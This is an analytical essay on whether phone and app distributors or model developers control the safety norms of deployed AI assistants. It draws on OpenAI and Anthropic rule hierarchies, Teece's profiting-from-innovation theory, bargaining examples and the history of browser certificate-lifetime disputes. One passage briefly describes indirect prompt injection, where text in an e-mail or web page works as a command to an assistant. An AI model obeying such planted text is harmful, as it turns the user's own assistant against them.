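# Whether control of distribution channels decides who sets the safety norms of deployed AI

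## What a deployed safety norm is and who can set it

Most people use AI models through another product, such as a phone's built-in assistant, an office suite, a search page or a messaging app. Such a product is a distribution channel, the firm that controls it is a distributor, and the firm that trained the model is the model developer. One company can be both distributor and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often they are separate companies, each with its own rules about what the model may do. Which firm's rules apply when they conflict matters to users and to regulators, who have to decide which firm to oversee.

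A deployed safety norm is a rule that in practice governs what a model in use will do, refuse, log or ask permission for. It can differ from anything either firm has published. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes its rules for model behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that the models on sale do not yet fully follow them. Anthropic makes a similar admission about its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. A published rule is therefore sometimes only weak evidence of the deployed norm.

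### Seven layers between a question and its answer

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her phone's assistant that she keeps thinking about hurting herself, and asks it not to tell her parents. The phone maker runs the assistant and licenses the model from another firm. At least seven layers can change what happens next. The times below are rough, and contracts can make any of them longer.

| Layer | Who controls it | Time to change | What it can override |
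| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training | Model developer, unless the distributor trains the model further | Weeks to months; days to restore an older version | Instructions from the deploying firm and the user |
| Developer's guardrails | Model developer, where it hosts the model | Hours to days | Any input or output that passes through its servers |
| Usage policy | Model developer, by contract | As long as the notice period | Nothing within a conversation; a breach can end the deploying firm's access |
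| Deploying firm's instructions | Phone maker or app maker | Minutes to hours | The developer's defaults and many user requests |
| Distributor's guardrails | Distributor | Hours to days | Any answer on its way to the screen |
| Store rules | Owner of the app store | Days for the text; removal of an app can be immediate | The presence of the whole app |
| Operating-system permissions | Owner of the operating system | Weeks to more than a year | The assistant's access to data, other apps and actions |

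Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. If the model came from OpenAI, its trained answer to the girl would follow a strict rule in the *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models. The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm, should convey that help exists, and should urge immediate help if the danger is imminent. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17, which cover her request for secrecy. They direct the model to take extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret and to steer the teenager towards trusted people offline.

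Those principles only help if something identifies her as a teenager. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does this itself. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that estimates users' ages and moves anyone it classifies as under 18 into a protected version, where parents with linked accounts can receive safety notifications in some high-risk situations. OpenAI has much less information about users who reach its model through another firm's assistant. It says that a model built into another business's product cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from that business. The phone maker may well know her age. The Next Web's *Apple previews its biggest parental controls update in years* reports that Apple requires a child account for users under 13 and offers one up to 18, and that the account turns on age protections across the device. The developer can therefore write the rule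 for teenagers, while the distributor has the age information needed to apply it.

Retraining is slow, so developers often patch a problem elsewhere first. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company first used a router to send chats showing acute distress to its reasoning models, then in October 2025 updated the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle them as well. Rolling back a model is quicker. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

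A guardrail is a filter or classifier outside the model that blocks certain inputs or outputs. The developer can run one only if the traffic passes through its servers. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, the distributor can host the model without the developer's guardrails and edit the developer's post-training. The usage policy, meaning the contract terms on what customers may do with the model, covers conduct outside the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI relies on it for spam and scams, for example, where the harm comes from what someone does with the text afterwards.

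The phone maker's instructions to the model come next. The model receives them as text along with the user's words, and rewriting them requires no training. Notebookcheck's *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* reports that the analyst Max Weinbach tested a beta of Apple's Siri and published an early line of its instructions. The line states that the model is software, without emotions, a body or a personal history. This is a safety norm for a lonely teenager using Siri, and Apple can reword it at any time.

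A distributor can also control layers that normally belong to the developer, as Apple does. Apple built its current models in collaboration with Google, but says it uses its own taxonomy of sensitive content, does its own post-training in many languages and has separate guardrail models for each. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that the amount of Google's assistant in the product was "none".

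App store rules apply to the girl's assistant only if someone downloaded it as an app, because a phone maker's own assistant comes with the phone. On a child account, parents also have some control through the store, since Apple lets them choose which apps are available when they set up the device (Apple, 2026). Operating-system permissions determine what an assistant can do beyond talking, such as reading her messages for context, calling a helpline or alerting a parent.

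Any of these layers can restrict what the user receives, and no other layer can undo that restriction, so content is permitted only if every layer allows it. In a post headed *Foundation Models* on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a health app reported that prompts mentioning diabetes or progesterone had worked for months but failed after an update to a beta of iOS 27, although the app's code had not changed. The developer had chosen Apple's more permissive guardrail setting, and the filter let the prompts through, but the model refused them. This is one report about unfinished software, and the change may have been a bug.

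Removing content can also make an answer less safe. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, published the instructions for an Apple filter that sorted image requests into "Safe" or "Unsafe" and listed self-harm as unsafe. That is reasonable for images, but a filter that crude on a text assistant would block supportive replies and helpline numbers along with dangerous material. Even if a developer makes its model offer help, it cannot make the distributor show that help to users.

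### What developers let business customers adjust

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the terms on which other firms may change how their models behave. OpenAI calls a business that builds on its models a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator", but "business customer" is clearer for both.

OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nothing said in a conversation can override them, including OpenAI's own system messages. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can vary them. Below those are developer rules, which a business customer can switch off, then user rules, which the user can switch off as well, and finally guidelines, which give way to mere context. The October 2025 edition places neighbouring topics at quite different levels:

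- The ban on encouraging self-harm is a root rule, so the phone maker cannot remove it.
- The ban on erotica is a system rule. OpenAI was exploring ways to relax it for adults, but a business customer could not relax it alone.
- The rule against giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice is a developer rule. A business customer can lift it by explicit instruction.
- The guidance on a warm, non-judgmental manner in talk about mental health is a user rule, open to change by the customer or the user.

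The phone maker could therefore change the tone of the answer to the girl's question, but it could not get the model to encourage self-harm by instructing it to. OpenAI has since revised the document. Its release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 describe new rules for teenagers and smaller edits, but no change to the levels. OpenAI may also insert system messages into a business customer's traffic, and the customer may not know they exist.

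Anthropic relies more on judgment and less on a fixed ranking. *Claude's new constitution* describes three "principals" whose wishes the model weighs: Anthropic, operators and users. The company may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and it wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, including to a paying operator. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar highlights the document's hard constraints and the general precedence it gives Anthropic's interests over those of operators and users, and he credits the company for stating this publicly.

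OpenAI's bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or mass surveillance apply to every deployment, but its commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information covers only products, such as ChatGPT, that it sells directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow that commitment but doesn't require them to. It justifies this latitude by arguing that firms with overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. That is plausible for one shopping chatbot among hundreds, but much less so for the assistant built into a phone, because a user who dislikes its rules may have to change phones to avoid them.

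### Content, data and dangerous capabilities

What the assistant tells the girl about self-harm depends on content rules, which govern what a model may say or depict. Whether her parents hear about her message depends on rules about data and permissions, which govern what an assistant may read, store, pass on or do on someone's behalf. A third kind of rule limits help with dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, where one successful user could harm a great many people. There is no reason to expect the same firm to control all three kinds of rules.

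Control over content rules is the most evenly shared, because every layer can block text. The owner of the operating system has the most control over data and permissions, since an assistant can read only what the system lets it read. This access raises a security problem as well as a commercial one. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that text in an e-mail or web page can reach the model alongside the user's instructions and work as a command. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and encryption does not stop it.

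That risk gives the system's owner a good argument for keeping control, and keeping control also keeps rivals out. In June 2026 Apple (2026) described a plan for the European Union called Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which competing assistants would reach the same features as Siri. Apple wanted to launch its new Siri there at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal Apple made, and Apple then gave no date for bringing the new Siri to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Model developers had no vote on the intermediary's design, although it would determine what their assistants could do on the phone.

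Developers have an advantage over distributors in controlling access to dangerous capabilities, at least while they keep the model on their own servers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two tiers of access to its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, both for defenders the company has approved. A distributor can refuse to carry such a model, but it cannot give users access to one that OpenAI has not supplied. Developers mostly lose this advantage with open-weight models.

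### Telling whose rule it is

A norm's content rarely shows who controls it. ChatGPT for Teens has break reminders and cues that it is AI. MacRumors' *Siri AI Might Tell You to Take Breaks* (2026) describes code found in an iOS beta for a message that would suggest a break after a long conversation and remind the user that Siri is not a person. OpenAI, a developer, wrote the first rule and Apple, a distributor, wrote the second, but a teenager would notice little difference between them.

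The thesis examined here is that the owner of a distribution channel sets the safety norms of the AI deployed through it, because the owner controls access to users and can often replace the model. On this view, a developer's rules apply in deployment only where the channel owner tolerates them.

The rival view is that the developer sets the safety norms, because it trains the behaviour into the model and can refuse to supply the model. On this view, the distributor can only choose among the options the developer leaves open and add its own prohibitions.

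Three questions help to separate these views in an actual case:

1. Whose rule held when developer and distributor differed? Cases in which both firms wanted the same thing are no help, however large the firms.
2. Who could change the rule without the other's consent? A phone maker can rewrite its instructions overnight, but it cannot rewrite a root rule in a model that OpenAI hosts.
3. What would each have lost by walking away? This is each firm's outside option, and the economist David Teece's theory of who profits from innovation gives reasons to expect that the owner of a scarce channel will have the better one.

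For the first question, it matters whether the distributor wants a stricter or a looser rule than the developer. A distributor that imposes a stricter content rule should succeed under both views, since any layer can block content. The thesis is supported when a distributor gets a looser rule than the developer wanted, or makes the developer change the model itself. Evidence for the rival view would be a developer keeping a limit that an important distributor wants removed, with the distributor either accepting the limit or going without the model.

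## Complementary assets, appropriability and bargaining over norms

The idea that channel owners have more bargaining power comes from a theory about profit. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, Teece asks why firms that invent something often earn little from it, while imitators, or firms that own something the inventor needs, do well. His answer depends mainly on how hard the innovation is to copy and who owns the other things a firm needs to sell it.

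Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep others from copying. Patents give limited protection because competitors can often invent around them at modest cost and infringement is hard to prove. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell its product without revealing how it works. Tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, spreads slowly because someone has to demonstrate it. Teece calls appropriability "tight" where copying is hard, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" where copying is almost impossible to prevent, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources.

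Complementary assets are the things a seller needs besides the innovation itself, such as factories, distribution, servicing and a brand. Some are generic. A running-shoe maker, for example, can use ordinary factory equipment for nearly everything except the moulds for the soles. An asset is specialised if there is one-way dependence between it and the innovation, and cospecialised if they depend on each other. The equipment for repairing Mazda's rotary engines was cospecialised, because the engines depended on repair shops having it and it was useful only if there were rotary engines to repair.

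Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| Copying | Assets the innovator needs | Who profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Generic | The innovator, who can simply license the technology |
| Hard | Specialised or cospecialised | Usually the innovator, who has time to build or buy the assets |
| Easy | Generic | Unclear: imitators can get the assets too, so nobody gains a hold through them |
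| Easy | Specialised or cospecialised | Often imitators or the assets' owners; an owner with a monopoly could take all the profit |

Complementary assets matter little while firms still compete over what the basic product should look like. Once one design wins, firms compete on price and scale, and access to those assets becomes critical.

Teece's main example is the CAT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, developed it from research he did in the late 1960s, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to realise how much they mattered. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric (GE) and Technicare had the engineers to do this, as well as experience of selling to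 hospitals and a reputation for good service. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had taken the lead from EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

EMI also suffered when the US government began in 1977 to require approval for hospital spending on such expensive machines, which severely cut the market. Teece also blames EMI for not seeking a partner such as Siemens. The case still fits the bottom row of the table well, but it concerns who earned the money from scanners rather than who decided how hospitals could use them.

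Teece comes closest to that second matter in his discussion of petrochemicals. A company that licenses a chemical process also needs the innovator's catalyst, and cannot work out how to make it by analysing a sample. The innovator can forbid the licensee to analyse the catalyst and can stop supplying it if the licensee breaks the contract, which might close the plant. The innovator can therefore enforce conditions on a customer's conduct long after the sale. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers is in much the same position, because the distributor needs new answers every day and the developer can stop providing them.

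### How well developers can protect their models

In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) classed AI as an enabling technology, one that drives change in the industries that adopt it, and argued that pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. Much deep-learning software was already open source, so firms using it had to compete through complements such as training data.

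In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply the 1986 framework to generative AI and reach a more mixed view. They think patents protect models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and much machine-learning research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, since developers can withhold their models' parameters, training data and fine-tuning methods, and training takes much skill learned by trial and error. They therefore conclude that pioneering developers currently enjoy tight appropriability. They call this conclusion interim because engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they doubt that secrecy or intellectual property will keep innovative entrants out for long.

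They treat a leak at Meta as a natural experiment. In early 2023 Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, and about a week later the model's parameters appeared on the forum 4chan. Within a month outsiders had produced versions that followed instructions and versions small enough to run on users' own devices. By the end of 2023, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups derived from Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers went on adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Copying alone evidently did not decide the market, which is why Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on complementary assets. They list six:

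- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run the model for users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data network effects, where feedback from users improves the model

Safety is on the list of complementary assets because audits, complaint handling and research into risks are expensive, and because a firm that already has them may be more credible to regulators and the public. Strict safety requirements could therefore strengthen the leading firms. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

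They forecast a highly concentrated market for models, with newcomers mostly confined to building applications on top, as on smartphones. They thought the best hope of avoiding this was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away, and Meta was the obvious candidate. Meta has since become less open. Xu, Wang and colleagues note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026) that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable parameters. Open models still exist, however, and the same paper cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

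Distribution is not one of the six assets. Azoulay and colleagues discuss it under running the model for users, where they observe that the owner of a browser or messaging app could make its preferred model the default and improve the answers with a user's location or browsing history. Large developers own or can buy most of the listed assets. Complementary-asset theory therefore favours whoever owns the scarce asset, who need not be the distributor. If anything, concentration among developers counts against the thesis that distributors set the norms, because a phone maker with three possible suppliers has less bargaining power over them than one with thirty.

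The economist Joshua Gans, replying to the paper on his blog, agrees that models are hard to protect and expects enough providers that having a model will not by itself give any firm much power. He is less convinced by the paper's list of complementary assets. He recalls that in the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the last stretch of the network to each user. Regulators worked to open up that infrastructure. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when those concerns arose, and it won by solving the internet's biggest problem, information overload. Gans does not claim to know what AI's biggest problem is, but he includes safety among the candidates.

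His example is a problem for the thesis, since the telephone companies were clearly distributors and did not end up with most of the profit, let alone control of what people did online. If safety turns out to be the decisive problem, the scarce asset may be a model that other firms can trust, and a developer could own such a model.

Much of the disagreement about copying is about how soon a copy arrives and what it is for. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones, so Grogan (2026) goes too far in claiming, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that open models have already reached the frontier. A delay of some months hardly matters for an assistant that summarises messages, but it could matter a lot for one that finds security flaws in software. A developer may therefore be easier to replace as a supplier of phone assistants than as a supplier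 of security tools.

A supplier can also become hard to replace as its customer learns to use its product. Xu and colleagues model a firm that adapts a developer's model for its own users and gradually learns the model's strengths, failures and the best ways to adapt it. Some of that knowledge is useless with another model. In their analysis, a developer may charge a low fee at first so that the customer uses the model heavily, learns a lot about it and stays. This is harder if the customer can apply its experience to a rival's model. A distributor could start with a good outside option and lose much of it within a few years, even without an exclusive contract.

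### Who has to answer for the result

In some work, an answer is of little use unless someone can take responsibility for it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "accountability assets" for complementary assets that make AI-supported results legitimate, auditable, reviewable and assignable to a responsible party. Examples are evidence trails, review procedures, escalation routes and a professional's signature. They point out that an audit conclusion has no value without supporting documents.

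One paper distinguishes the interface boundary, where a user asks for something and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility and evidence lie. An AI agent might take over the interface at an accounting firm while the accountants keep the duty to sign off the audit. Whether responsibility can move too depends on how hard the result is to check and whether law, contract or professional rules let another party answer for it. Extracting figures from invoices is easy to check, so the firm can leave it to an outside service, but it can't hand over an audit opinion in the same way.

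Accountability assets matter most when appropriability is weak. A competitor can use another model to produce a similar draft or summary, but it may not be able to reproduce the evidence, the review process or the authority to sign. This gives a hospital or an audit firm some power over norms that neither the developer nor the owner of the distribution channel has. It can insist on its own rules for logging and human review because it cannot use output that doesn't meet them.

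Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) warn in a companion article, *Going Headless?*, that specialist software firms can lose that power if they let a general-purpose agent handle all contact with the customer. A firm may expect to give up only the user interface, then find that the agent's owner also controls the record of which tools ran and the place where people approve results. Open technical standards for connecting tools don't prevent this, because the agent's owner still chooses which tools the agent uses. Both papers rely on theory and illustrations, and neither measures how often firms lose control this way.

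### From profit to norms

Teece quotes someone in the personal computer business who said in 1986 that "the point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". Whoever gets the profit does not necessarily write the rules, and Teece never claimed otherwise. A bargaining example with invented numbers illustrates why.

Suppose a developer and a distributor can earn 100 together by putting a model on a phone. If they fail to agree, the developer can earn 30 elsewhere and the distributor 60, perhaps with a rival's model. The deal therefore earns them 10 more in total than no deal. If they share that gain equally, a standard assumption, the developer gets 35 and the distributor 65.

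Now the two firms consider a stricter safety norm, which would cost the distributor 8 in lost use and save the developer 12 in lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The total rises to 104, the gain from the deal rises to 14, and the split becomes 37 and 67. The developer reaches this split by paying the distributor 10 more than before, for example by lowering its licence fee. Each firm is then better off by 2, so both accept the stricter norm.

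If the norm would save the developer only 5, the total falls to 97 and the split is 33.5 and 63.5. Both firms are worse off than under the lax norm, so neither wants the strict one.

The last column below swaps the outside options, so that the developer is the stronger firm. Each split gives the developer's share first.

| Norm | Total | Distributor stronger | Developer stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
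| Lax | 100 | 35 / 65 | 65 / 35 |
| Strict, saving the developer 12 | 104 | 37 / 67 | 67 / 37 |
| Strict, saving the developer 5 | 97 | 33.5 / 63.5 | 63.5 / 33.5 |

The firms choose the same norm in both columns. If *T* is the total, *a* the developer's outside option and *b* the distributor's, the developer gets (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2 and the distributor gets (*T* + *b* − *a*)/2. As long as the norm changes only *T*, both firms want the norm that makes *T* largest. If they can make side payments, bargaining power therefore affects how they split the total but not which norm they choose.

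A lax norm on a dominant distributor's phone is weak evidence that the distributor imposed it, because the developer may have preferred it too, given the price. A company's size and profit alone are not enough to establish who sets the norms.

### When power does reach the norm

The result depends on one side being able to pay the other. Suppose the developer sells at a fixed price and the distributor must bear the cost of 8 itself. The strict norm would leave the distributor with 57, less than the 60 it could earn elsewhere, so it would refuse a norm that is worth 4 to the pair. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a related failure in which one side lacks the cash to pay the other for a better decision. He also notes that the basic theory assumes both sides have the same information. That assumption is doubtful for safety, because a distributor can hardly check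 how much a developer fears a scandal.

Some firms will not give up a norm for any payment. Suppose the developer insists on the strict norm even though it saves only 5. The firms would still earn 97 together, more than the 90 they could earn separately, so the distributor accepts the norm. Now suppose a rival's model improves, and the distributor could earn 68 without this developer. The firms would then earn 98 separately, more than the 97 they would earn together under the strict norm, so the developer must give up either the norm or the channel.

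Outside options affect the norm when one firm treats its rule as non-negotiable. Such a rule survives in a channel only if its net cost to the developer and distributor together is smaller than the total gain from their deal, and that gain shrinks as the model becomes easier to replace. The same limit applies when the distributor is the one that won't negotiate, if the developer has other ways to reach users. OpenAI's root rules and Anthropic's hard constraints look like non-negotiable rules, although publishing such a rule costs a developer little until an important customer asks for an exception.

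Bargaining also goes wrong when the harm falls on people outside the deal, such as a 15-year-old who asks her phone about self-harm. Suppose the strict norm costs the distributor 8, saves the developer 5 and spares users harm worth 20. Society gains 17, but the two firms together lose 3, so they choose the lax norm regardless of which firm controls the channel or has more bargaining power.

Law can change that outcome by banning the lax norm or by making one of the firms pay for the harm. If that firm had to pay 20, the two firms together would get 80 under the lax norm and 97 under the strict one. In this simple example it does not matter which firm pays, because the two can adjust the price between them, but it can matter in the fuller model of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari.

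Contracts also leave some questions open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that has ordered copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract does not provide for another print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. This is residual control, the right to decide everything about an asset that its owner has not signed away.

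Hart's example of a power plant next to a coal mine is closer to a dispute about safety. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later ash turns out to be the problem, and low-ash coal costs the mine more to produce. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal until the plant pays extra. "Safe" is at least as hard to define in a contract as "pure", and new versions of a model can raise new questions every few months.

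Residual control over a phone assistant is usually divided. Whoever hosts the model decides how it answers unforeseen kinds of request, and the phone maker decides what the assistant may read or do. Hydari and Muzaffar apply the same reasoning to partnerships between specialist software firms and the owners of AI agents. A contract can describe how the integration works today, but it cannot fully settle what happens if the agent's owner changes how it ranks tools or launches a competing feature. In those cases, the owner of the interface usually decides.

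Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate costlessly once the new question is clear. The asset owner will then sell the decision if the other side values it more, so ownership again affects how the gains are split but not what is decided. In practice, renegotiation takes time. If users discover a dangerous behaviour, someone has to respond before the firms can reach an agreement, and until they do, the asset owner's rule is the deployed norm.

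Ownership also affects norms through investment, though more slowly, and this was Grossman and Hart's main interest. Firms invest more when they expect to keep the returns. Apple has a reason to build guardrails for its own phones, while an outside developer has little reason to build age checks for a device it cannot alter. Over the years, such investments change the costs in the example, the 8 and the 12, and therefore which norm suits both firms.

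### What the cases should show

This reasoning leads to several predictions about disputes between developers and distributors, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

1. Distributors should dominate most where models are easily copied or replaced. With good substitutes available, or an open-weight model on their own servers, they should be able to get looser rules than the developer wants. A distributor that has several equivalent models to choose from and still accepts a costly restriction would count against this.
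2. Where firms are willing to trade, prices should vary more than norms. A large distributor of a hosted model should pay less than a small one but get much the same rules for the same use. If large distributors regularly get looser rules, power affects norms more directly than the bargaining example allows.
3. A dispute over a truly non-negotiable rule should end with the other side accepting the rule or leaving. If a developer grants an exception in return for money, the rule was negotiable after all.
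4. When a question arises that the contract does not cover, the first rule should come from the owner of the relevant asset. That means the firm hosting the model for what the model says, and the owner of the operating system for what the assistant can read or do.
5. Where the harm falls mainly on outsiders, norms should tighten after new laws, lawsuits or public anger, whoever owns the channel. A firm that accepts a real loss to tighten a norm without such pressure would be a counterexample.
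6. In regulated professions, whoever must answer for the result should keep control of review and records, even if another firm owns the interface. The prediction fails if hospitals or auditors routinely accept the interface owner's rules on these matters while remaining legally responsible.

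## Web browsers and smartphones: two earlier cases

Browser makers and phone makers set rules for other firms' products long before those products included AI models. Two of their disputes with suppliers are useful tests because the public record shows what each side wanted, which is usually secret in contracts between AI firms.

### How a browser's list becomes a veto

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate as evidence that the server belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities, or issuers, sign these files after checking at least that the applicant controls the domain. They include companies such as DigiCert and Sectigo, and non-profits such as Let's Encrypt.

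A careless or dishonest certificate issuer could vouch for an impostor, so browsers do not accept every issuer's signature. The browser follows the chain of signatures back to its starting point, the root, and checks whether that root is on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. If it isn't, the visitor sees a warning page instead of the site.

The firm that keeps this list, known as a root store, has a veto over issuers. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024) explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that nobody will buy certificates from an issuer that the root stores do not accept, either directly or through another issuer's signature. They put the combined share of Apple, Microsoft and Google at about 90% of browser use on both desktops and phones in 2023. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google can remove an issuer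 that breaks the rules from Chrome's list, or limit which of the issuer's certificates Chrome accepts.

Many lawyers and engineers had expected governments to hold this position. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, describes a 1995 Utah law that made a state agency the root, and Malaysia enacted legislation based on it. Private firms built the working system instead. Some governments now run issuers within that system, but they don't control it.

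Issuers do have a formal say in the rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers that writes a common standard called the Baseline Requirements. A ballot passes only if two-thirds of the voting issuers and more than half of the voting browser makers support it, so on paper issuers can block any rule they dislike.

### The rule that issuers voted down

A certificate records who controlled a domain on the day it was issued. The domain may later change hands, or a thief may copy the key, and the certificate will still look valid until it expires. The methods for cancelling certificates early are unreliable. Shorter lifetimes reduce the risk, but website operators must then replace certificates more often.

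Helme, a security researcher, recounts a first attempt in February 2017 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from about three years to about one. Issuers rejected it by 24 votes to 1, with only Let's Encrypt in favour. The Forum then settled on 825 days. In 2019 Google proposed a limit of about 13 months. Every browser maker that voted supported it, but the issuers again rejected it. The counts below come from the Forum's records: *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), *Ballot SC031* (2020) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

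| Vote | Proposal | Issuers: yes / no / abstain | Browser makers: yes / no / abstain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | Cut the maximum from 825 days to about 13 months | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | Write the browser makers' own rules into the common standard | 15 / 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | Cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Passed |

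The issuers' objections in 2019 were mostly about their customers. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why Entrust Datacard, a large issuer, voted no. He wrote that the problems were hypothetical and that nobody had supplied a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited polls of website owners, including one in which 81% of the DigiCert customers who responded opposed the change and 70% had no automatic way to replace certificates. Google argued that mistakes lasted too long. An issuer could reuse its checks for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so an error might take four and a half years to disappear.

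Apple ended the argument at a Forum meeting in February 2020 by announcing that its products would reject any certificate issued from 1 September with a lifetime of more than 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned customers that Apple might also stop trusting the root of any issuer of such a certificate on Macs and iPhones. In *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, DigiCert's Coclin (2020) wrote that Apple had acted "unilaterally" after the Forum had voted the change down. Mozilla followed Apple, and Google soon did too.

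Apple could impose the limit without the Forum's consent because it only had to change its own software. A website normally presents the same certificate to every visitor, and few owners would buy one that failed on iPhones, so the limit also affected people who had never used an Apple product. The Forum explained in 2020 that an issuer seeking the trust of every browser must satisfy the most restrictive browser policy on each matter.

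In July 2020 the Forum changed its standard to match the browser makers' rules. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no the year before, seven now voted yes, four voted no again and one abstained. Cisco, which votes with the browser makers, supported the 398-day limit but abstained. In *VOTING BEGINS*, its representative, Purvis (2020), expressed concern about the precedent of adopting rules that the Forum had previously rejected and its effect on collaboration.

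Apple also proposed the much stricter schedule of 2025, and this time an issuer, Sectigo, endorsed it alongside Google and Mozilla. No issuer voted against it. Six of the issuers that had refused 13 months in 2019 accepted 47 days. They may have been persuaded, or they may have seen no point in opposing a change Apple could impose anyway; the votes don't show which. The cost to issuers had probably fallen too, since automation was more common and issuers had learned to sell subscriptions that cover many short-lived certificates. SSL.com, an issuer, reports in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that it moved to 198-day certificates in March 2026 without changing customers' annual billing.

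This is unusually clear evidence of whose rule holds when supplier and distributor disagree, because the same proposal failed in a vote and then took effect by one distributor's decision. Apple also went further than a simple ban by making suppliers change the product itself for every buyer. The case is evidence only about stricter rules, since the votes never tested whether a browser maker could force issuers to accept a laxer one.

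The result also fits the earlier bargaining example, in which bargaining power can affect the norm when the firms cannot pay each other. Browser makers and issuers have no licence fee to adjust, and Grindal and colleagues saw no sign that browser makers sell places on their lists. Issuers therefore could not offer payment for a longer certificate lifetime. They were also easy to replace. In a January 2023 sample of websites, 61% of the certificates came from Let's Encrypt, which charges nothing.

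Browser makers keep adding their own rules. From March 2027, Chrome will require issuers to offer automatic issuing and renewal for every type of website certificate it trusts. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) introduced rules, in force since July, meant to make issuers' operations easier to understand and audit. Google (2026) is also developing a more compact kind of certificate with partners, and has no immediate plan to accept certificates in the traditional format that use cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

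### Removing an issuer that was too big to remove at once

Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers can't simply dictate rules, because a browser that blocks too many sites may lose users to one that doesn't, so its maker has to negotiate. In the ballots they reviewed, from 2012 to 2022, they count 156 that both browser makers and issuers supported and only four that browser makers supported and issuers opposed. However, issuers may have supported some rules they disliked because they knew about the veto.

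The removal of Symantec, once the largest certificate issuer, tested the limits of the browser makers' veto. In March 2017 Google proposed to stop trusting all of Symantec's existing certificates in stages. It accused Symantec of failing to validate certificates properly over several years and of letting at least four other parties use its systems to issue them without enough supervision. The number of suspect certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, a figure Symantec disputed.

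Google withdrew trust from Symantec gradually because the company was so large. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, and Firefox data showed that its certificates accounted for 42% of that browser's certificate checks. Rejecting them all at once would have caused many error pages in Chrome, and Google feared that users would learn to ignore warnings. It also expected people to blame the browser if only one browser acted. In the public discussion, a site owner complained that Google was punishing honest websites for their issuer's conduct. Chrome eventually stopped accepting the certificates in two main steps. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, version 66 rejected those issued before June 2016 and version 70 began rejecting the rest.

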